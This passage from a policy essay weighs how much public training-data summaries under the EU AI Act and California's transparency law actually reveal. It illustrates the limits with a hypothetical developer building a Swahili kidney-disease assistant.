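Orr also objects that documentation tends to turn a messy process into a tidy story afterwards. A year after deleting the high creatinine values, the hospital's analyst might sincerely remember doing so "for data quality". A law meant to reveal developers' reasons would therefore have to require them to keep notes as they work, not just add a question about reasons.

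Supporters of disclosure reply that general information is much better than none. A group of researchers and organisations told the appeal court that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material and test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, adds that basic facts about training data can help people identify problems with copyright, bias and market concentration.

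Naming a public dataset in a summary can be more informative than several pages of description, because readers can then use what others have learned about it. If a developer lists C4, a reader can look up which pages its word list removed. If the summary lists DCLM-baseline, the reader can find out which benchmarks overlap with it and be more cautious about the model's scores on them.

General disclosure helps most with developers who rely on public data, because outsiders cannot download and examine licensed data or a company's own web pages. Orr is right that the present rules leave the main reasons undisclosed, but his argument supports adding to the summaries rather than abandoning them.

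### Whether a reader could judge fitness for use

Suppose a developer in Nairobi wants to build an assistant that answers questions about kidney disease in Swahili. She reads the European summary of a general-purpose model, which its maker has filled in honestly and completely. Within a few minutes, she can reject the model if Swahili is not among the languages or if the latest data are too old to include current treatments.

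If the model passes, she still cannot tell whether it is suitable. The summary does not have to give the amount of Swahili text or explain whether a filter removed medical pages along with sexual ones. The list of domains favours websites with a lot of content, so small Swahili health sites may be missing from it even if the model's maker used them. She also cannot find out who labelled the examples of good medical answers, or what instructions they were given. California's statement would include the purpose of the cleaning, but it need not describe the filter or its effect on Swahili pages.

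She would have to test the model with Swahili-speaking kidney specialists. If she builds her product for the European market, she can also ask the model's maker for the documentation that the AI Act reserves for business customers, which must cover where the data came from and how it was filtered and cleaned. A patient who later receives a wrong answer from the assistant has no right to that documentation and can read only the public summary.
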